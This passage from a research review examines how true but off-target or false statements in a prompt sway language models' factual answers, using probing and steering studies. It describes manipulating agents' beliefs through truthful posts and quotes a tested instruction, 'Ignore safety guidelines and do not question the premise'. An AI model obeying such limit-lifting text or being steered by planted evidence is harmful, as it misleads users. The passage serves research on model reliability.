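If the historian's note lowered the log odds of Switzerland over Germany by 2.3 and the random note lowered them by 0.8, presumed relevance would account for about 1.5 of the drop. The remaining 0.8 could come from entrainment, from association, or from the model not giving the random note full weight. The notes should be the same length, and none should mention a country.

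Models may be able to use the random note. It offers another explanation for why the sentence is in the prompt, which should weaken the inference that the sentence answers the question. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models discount one possible cause when another explains the evidence, and do so more strongly than people. This discounting weakened in many models when the prompt contained a lot of irrelevant material, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. People also take selection into account, learning most effectively from examples when they know that a teacher chose them (Ouyang and Frank, *Pedagogical learning*, 2017).

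#### Advice and overheard answers

The closest experiment is in Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. They then saw another player's number, labelled either as that player's advice or as an answer the models had secretly observed. After seeing it, they could revise their estimates.

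Both models moved less towards advice than towards an observed answer. They also moved further when the two players' rewards were aligned than when the players were competing. Entrainment alone would not explain either difference. The test is imperfect because a player could give advice that differed from its real answer. It also used numbers the models were unsure of, rather than off-target facts.

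In a second experiment, four kinds of speaker, from strangers to romantic partners, recommended a product or treatment and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. The ratings of models without extended reasoning correlated above 0.78 with those of an ideal listener who weighs the speaker's goodwill and incentives. For reasoning models, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.72. With transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlation fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the match. So models can allow for a speaker's motives when a short prompt states them, but often fail to when they must infer them from a long, messy text.

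#### Reliable and unreliable speakers

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting but equally plausible facts and varied the source. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible source repeated its claim several times. Repetition by one source adds little evidence, so it would not change a careful listener's mind, but entrainment could easily produce the reversal. *Hearsay or Fact?* also cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

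*Under the Influence* (2026) describes the ability to monitor other people's reliability and motives as a cornerstone of human social learning. Because real sources already have reputations, an experiment has to separate that monitoring from familiarity with a name. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this by inventing informants, giving each a record of past accuracy and keeping the claim the same across informants. An experimenter could use the same design with off-target facts.

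Kim and colleagues tested a more extreme kind of unreliability, using added text that gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions rose from 67% to 85%, about as high as with proper evidence. The model therefore used the guesses about as often as proper evidence, though it reported less confidence in its answers (0.84 compared with 0.94). But every guess was correct, so following them improved the model's score.

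#### Telling the model what is missing

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models have no mechanism for recognising and correcting biased samples. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* offers a simple test of this, which asks models how important a trait is for identifying good candidates when it is almost equally common among good and bad ones. One version of the prompt gives both percentages, and the other omits the figure for bad candidates. A model that ignored the omission would rate the trait as more important in the second version.

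In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to full disclosure. They showed models sets of truthful posts about news events and asked whether the posts supported an unverified claim that none of them established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of these claims. One model read the number 13, which appeared near reports about hostages, as the number of hostages. Applying the maxim of relation can lead to this kind of inference.

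A post's influence depended on the text around it. Removing the post that was most persuasive on its own weakened belief in the claim much more than removing a random one. But adding that post to ordinary reports about the same event had no consistent effect across six models. An effect that came from the post's words alone would more likely have appeared in both settings.

A separate program then checked whether any single post directly supported the claim and reported the result to the model. This raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by between 5.6 and 29 percentage points, with no change to the posts. Some of the gain may have come from the models becoming more cautious about all claims. Of the 238 claims in the test, 158 were rumours, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 66%. The program also found no directly supporting post for 61% of the claims that weren't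 rumours, so its reports could have led models to reject claims they should have accepted.

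## Is the knowledge lost, or present and unused?

Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so an added statement can't erase knowledge stored there. It is harder to tell whether the model still represents the correct answer while it gives a wrong one. When the added text is false, researchers can often restore the correct answer by altering the model's internal state. There is much less evidence for true but off-target facts, though in a few cases it suggests that the correct answer can be restored there too.

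### Three senses of having knowledge

A model can have a piece of knowledge in three senses:

1. Its weights store the fact, so some prompt will bring it out.
2. Its internal state represents the fact during this particular response.
3. The fact governs the output, so changing its representation would change the answer.

If a model normally gives Switzerland as the home of Jamalzadeh's first wife but answers Germany after reading the hint, it may have failed to recall the first marriage this time, or it may have recalled it and answered Germany anyway. Each kind of evidence can settle only part of this question.

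| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again without the added statement | The weights store the answer | Whether the model recalled it during the failed response |
| Reading internal states with a trained probe | The state contains information about the answer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Changing internal states | The output depends on what changed | What role the changed part normally plays |

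SaliTrap's follow-up questions, for example, belong in the top row.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. *LUMOS* (2026) trains one to distinguish between the states at the end of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. But a probe can succeed without detecting the model's knowledge. For example, it might predict failure just because the subject is obscure. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates private information, such as whether recall succeeded, from features of the question that any model would represent. If a probe trained on another model's states does equally well, the original probe is probably using such features.

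Knowledge can also seem hidden when it is visible in the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits separated valid from invalid conclusions well, scoring 0.887 where 1 is perfect, but the models' cut-off between the two answers was in the wrong place. Adding four worked examples to the prompt shifted the gaps to fit the cut-off while largely preserving their order, and accuracy recovered to 82%. Text in a prompt can therefore change many answers without changing much of the information behind them.

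*Legible Failures* (2026) uses disagreement between a probe and the model's output to detect errors. The facts in its tests came from the prompt and changed on every trial, so the probe could not have been detecting memorised facts. The paper notes that earlier attempts to turn information a probe can read into correct answers had failed.

#### Recall takes several steps

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, separated the request for a fact from the fact itself. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They then found a direction r in the model's internal state that distinguished a question about Kenya from one about China, after removing the part that encoded the continent. To reverse the request, they changed the state h to

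h − 2αr

where α is the state's distance along r from the midpoint between the two questions.

The request was readable in earlier layers than those where reversing it had any effect. In somewhat later layers, reversing it changed both the answer and the continent the model went on to represent, with random changes of the same size as a control. The pattern varied between models, and Llama had no sustained stretch of layers where reversing the request had this effect.

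A true hint could interfere at this stage. The sentence about Jamalzadeh's second marriage might turn a request about the first wife into one about the second. The first wife's country might then never appear in the model's internal state, even though the weights store it. A probe of that state would not detect the country, and it would be wrong to call the knowledge present and unused.

### Corrections that a task suppresses

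*Knowing but Not Correcting* (May 2026) tested whether models still correct a false premise when it is part of an ordinary task, using 300 premises that cover seven kinds of error. When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car launched in 2012. When the same premise appeared in a request for a LaTeX literature review limited to what the user had outlined, the model wrote about the car's public debut in 2008.

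| Model | Corrected when asked directly | Also corrected in every task version | Share of corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
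| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

These rates are much higher than the chance of failure on a single request. The researchers tried up to ten task versions of each premise and counted the correction as lost if the model accepted the premise in any of them. A model that accepted each premise 20% of the time, independently, would lose

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

of its corrections. In a separate test of the full task wording, GPT-5.1 treated 30% of the premises as fact, Gemini 3 Flash 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4%.

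Most of the effect came from instructions about what to leave out. Telling a model about the user's background raised acceptance by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while a mild instruction to add nothing extra raised it by 10.1 points. Stronger instructions had much larger effects.

| Instruction | GPT-5.1 accepted the premise | DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 10.3% | 26.3% |
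| No extra explanations | 18.3% | 34.0% |
| No need to verify the basics | 61.0% | 38.3% |
| Publication-ready text for a professor | 87.3% | 62.7% |
| State it as fact, without caveats | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Ignore safety guidelines and do not question the premise | 38.0% | 30.7% |

When a model omits a correction because the user has forbidden caveats, it is following an instruction. The omission makes the model less reliable, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the relevant knowledge.

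#### Did the model still register the error?

Qwen3.5-9B corrected 134 false premises when asked about them directly but accepted them within a task. Its internal states at the false claim were almost identical in the direct question and the task, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The claim's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is under the model, was also similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the premises.

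This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the published examples, the instruction to add nothing comes after the false claim, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the states at the claim, as in the GPT-2 comparison. Only the user's background comes before the claim, and it had almost no effect on acceptance. Perplexity also doesn't measure falsehood, since a true claim about an obscure subject can be as unexpected as a false one.

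At the last position in the prompt, the states for the two versions overlapped in layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23 and were slightly closer after that. The researchers conclude that the model commits to a type of response in the middle layers. But the two versions also differ in length, wording and requested format, any of which could separate the states. Comparing task prompts that the model corrected with task prompts that it accepted would isolate the decision better.

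#### What brought the corrections back

The interventions are better evidence. One took the average difference between the model's states for direct questions and for task prompts, and added it to the model's state as it wrote. Another identified tokens that drew much more attention in late layers than in early ones, usually those of the false claim, and added their average representation near the end of the network.

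| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B: corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: exam score | Llama-3.1-8B: corrected | Llama-3.1-8B: exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Add the correction direction | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Amplify the claim's tokens | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Llama starts at 39.6% because the researchers chose the premises based on Qwen's failures. The exam scores come from 233 questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The large unexplained gains suggest that the scores partly reflect something other than reasoning, such as answer format.

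In a separate comparison on Qwen, the learned direction restored 50% of the corrections, while a random direction restored 10%. Amplifying the detected tokens restored 35%, compared with 10% for amplifying tokens at random positions. Disturbing the model therefore explains only a small part of the recovery, and Qwen could still produce many of the corrections with the task in its prompt. However, the main tests contained only false premises, and refusals or remarks that the claim could not be verified also counted as corrections, so some of the gain may reflect greater caution.

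This case is only partly comparable to off-target facts, because its premise is false and the harmless wording suppresses a correction that the user didn't request. The Jamalzadeh question, by contrast, is a direct request for the answer, and nothing in the prompt discourages the model from giving it.

### Right answers that lead partway through

The logit lens shows which answer a model ranks highest after each layer. It applies the model's final matrix to the state at that layer, which gives provisional logits. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, used it on 500 questions where a supplied text conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. In 154 of these cases, it ranked first in the intermediate layers but fell behind in later ones, and in the other 128 it stayed first until the last step.

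These cases involve the opposite conflict, in which the text was right and the model's memory overrode it. The 56% also includes any answer that led at even one layer, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often plausible wrong answers do the same.

A correct answer can also be recoverable without being the leading token at any layer. In the Honda example, "French" was not the leading token in the middle or later layers, but disabling some attention heads still restored it.

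### Choosing between memory and context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in a model's internal state that controls whether the model answers from memory or from its prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B false statements such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told the model either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They trained the model on this task, then looked for the part of its internal state that differed between the two instructions.

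They found it in layer 16. If u is a direction of length one and h is the state at the last position, they replaced h with

h − (u·h)u + cu

This replaces the component of h along u with a fixed value c. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the statement, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory.

With no instruction in the prompt, changing c made the trained model give both answers correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had explicit instructions. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the instruction-tuned model that had not been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

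A model that repeats a false statement can often still reach the correct answer, but that answer may not be present at layer 16. The model mostly brought in the statement's answer after layer 24, and the researchers suggest that a later layer retrieves one answer or the other, depending on the direction. In that case, the unused answer would be stored and retrievable but not yet represented at layer 16.

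#### Heads that carry both

Earlier work had divided attention heads into memory heads and context heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can act as either. They ranked Gemma-2B's heads by their effect when a single false sentence contradicted the model's knowledge. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the contradiction was a coherent false paragraph.

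Switching off several heads at once is risky. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the correct answer was 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to later heads changing their role when earlier ones change. To address this, they run the model twice. They save the selected heads' outputs from a run without intervention, then add scaled copies of those outputs in the second run.

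Gemma-2B could still produce almost all the correct answers that a false paragraph had suppressed. Across six kinds of factual question, it was right 78.1% of the time with no conflict and 0.2% with the false paragraph. Running the model twice raised accuracy with the false paragraph to 73.4%.

A small theoretical model shows how memory and context can share a head. In it, the answer from memory wins when

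e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

where C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the context's answer and to the fact's subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes the answer from each. Lost attention and a stronger rival are therefore two ways to get the same failure.

### What carries over to true statements

Unlike the fact about Jamalzadeh's second wife, all of these false contexts give a rival answer to the question. The direction that Minder and colleagues found might matter if the model treats the hint as an answer, but it would not help a model that mixes up the two marriages. The direction also works best when a model can copy the answer from the statement. The attention heads involved may also differ for a true hint, since they already vary between two kinds of false context.

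The closest evidence with true statements comes from Liu and Chu. A related true statement lowered their tuned Llama model's accuracy, and switching off a shared set of heads recovered nearly all of the loss, so most of the lost answers were still available in that model. Doing the same barely helped the base Gemma model.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) claims much more broadly that any context suppresses what a model has learned, even if the context is irrelevant. It cites Cheng et al. (2024), where six models did not use their trained answers in over 60% of such cases. That is hard to reconcile with *Stochastic Chameleons*, where unrelated facts lowered Llama-3's accuracy by only four points. The two studies may measure different things, since many answers can change without much change in accuracy.

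An experimenter could test the Jamalzadeh case directly, using a model that reliably answers Switzerland without the hint.

| Intervention with the hint in the prompt | What recovery of "Switzerland" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Set the memory-or-context direction to memory | The model had treated the hint as the answer |
| Restore the request for the first wife's country | The hint had changed which fact the model looked up |
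| Remove the hint's contribution to the logit of "Germany" | The right answer was present but outscored |

Each intervention would need a random change of the same size for comparison. The interventions should also not change the answer when the question is about the second wife.

### Does context blur the line between true and false?

Many models have a direction in their internal states that separates true statements from false ones. If an off-target fact in the context weakened that separation, the model might lose some of the information it needs to answer correctly.

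In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how irrelevant text affects such directions. They measured how true a probe rated a statement on its own, after a relevant premise and after an unrelated one, then divided the shift from the unrelated premise by the shift from the relevant one. In Llama-2-7B, with probes trained without premises, this ratio was often close to one, meaning that unrelated sentences, and even strings of random characters, moved the rating about as much as relevant evidence did. Training the probes with premises lowered the ratio to between about 0.4 and 0.8.

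If a probe's rating falls after an off-target fact, the probe may therefore be at fault. But the directions that probes find do have some influence on the model. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's representation of a premise along these directions towards "false", the rating of statements that followed from the premise dropped by up to about ten percentage points.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, subtracted the state for a false response from the state for a true one, with and without context. The two differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers of all four models. Their directions became more alike in the middle layers, then either stayed that way or moved apart again. Context usually made the difference larger, so true and false responses became easier to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, the squared length of the difference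 grew by 1% to 34%.

Most of that context was relevant to the statements. The closest match to off-target facts was a set of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Going by the reported figures, these changed the squared length in Llama's last layer by −5% to +31%, depending on the dataset, so on average irrelevant text didn't make the distinction less clear. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent link between these changes and the model's output probabilities, and they didn't intervene on the states, so a clear internal distinction doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

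### Should true statements make a model more accurate?

One theory predicts that true context helps a model answer correctly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that tracks whether a text has been truthful so far can therefore predict the rest of it better.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of facts in which either both facts were true or both had random answers. The model first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true from false. When the first fact is true, its subject and answer partly cancel out in the model's state vector, which makes the vector shorter. The model then rescales every state vector to a standard length, which enlarges shorter vectors more and widens the gaps between logits. The researchers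 proved that, in this model, the correct answer for the second fact has clearly the highest logit after a true fact, but only ties for the highest after a false one.

Llama-3-8B behaved similarly, with a probability of naming the right language about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. But the comparison has no condition without added sentences, so it doesn't show whether true sentences are better than none. The evidence that falsehoods cluster is also thin. It comes from news articles in which annotators marked events that had not happened, and an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

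True context sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In Llama-3.1-8B, related true facts made the correct answer more likely on average, as the theory predicts, but unrelated ones made it slightly less likely. TruthTrap's hints halved accuracy. A model that can't tell whether a hint is true would get little of the predicted benefit, and the models rated fewer than half of TruthTrap's English hints as true.

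The theory also leaves out wrong answers that resemble the right one. In the toy model, the first fact is random and doesn't favour any particular wrong answer to the second. Widening the gaps between logits helps whichever answer is ahead. If the correct answer leads a single rival by 1 logit, doubling the gap raises its probability from 73% to 88%, but if a hint has put the rival ahead by 1, the same doubling lowers the correct answer's probability from 27% to 12%. So a model that recognised the hint about Jamalzadeh's second marriage as true could become more confident in the wrong country.
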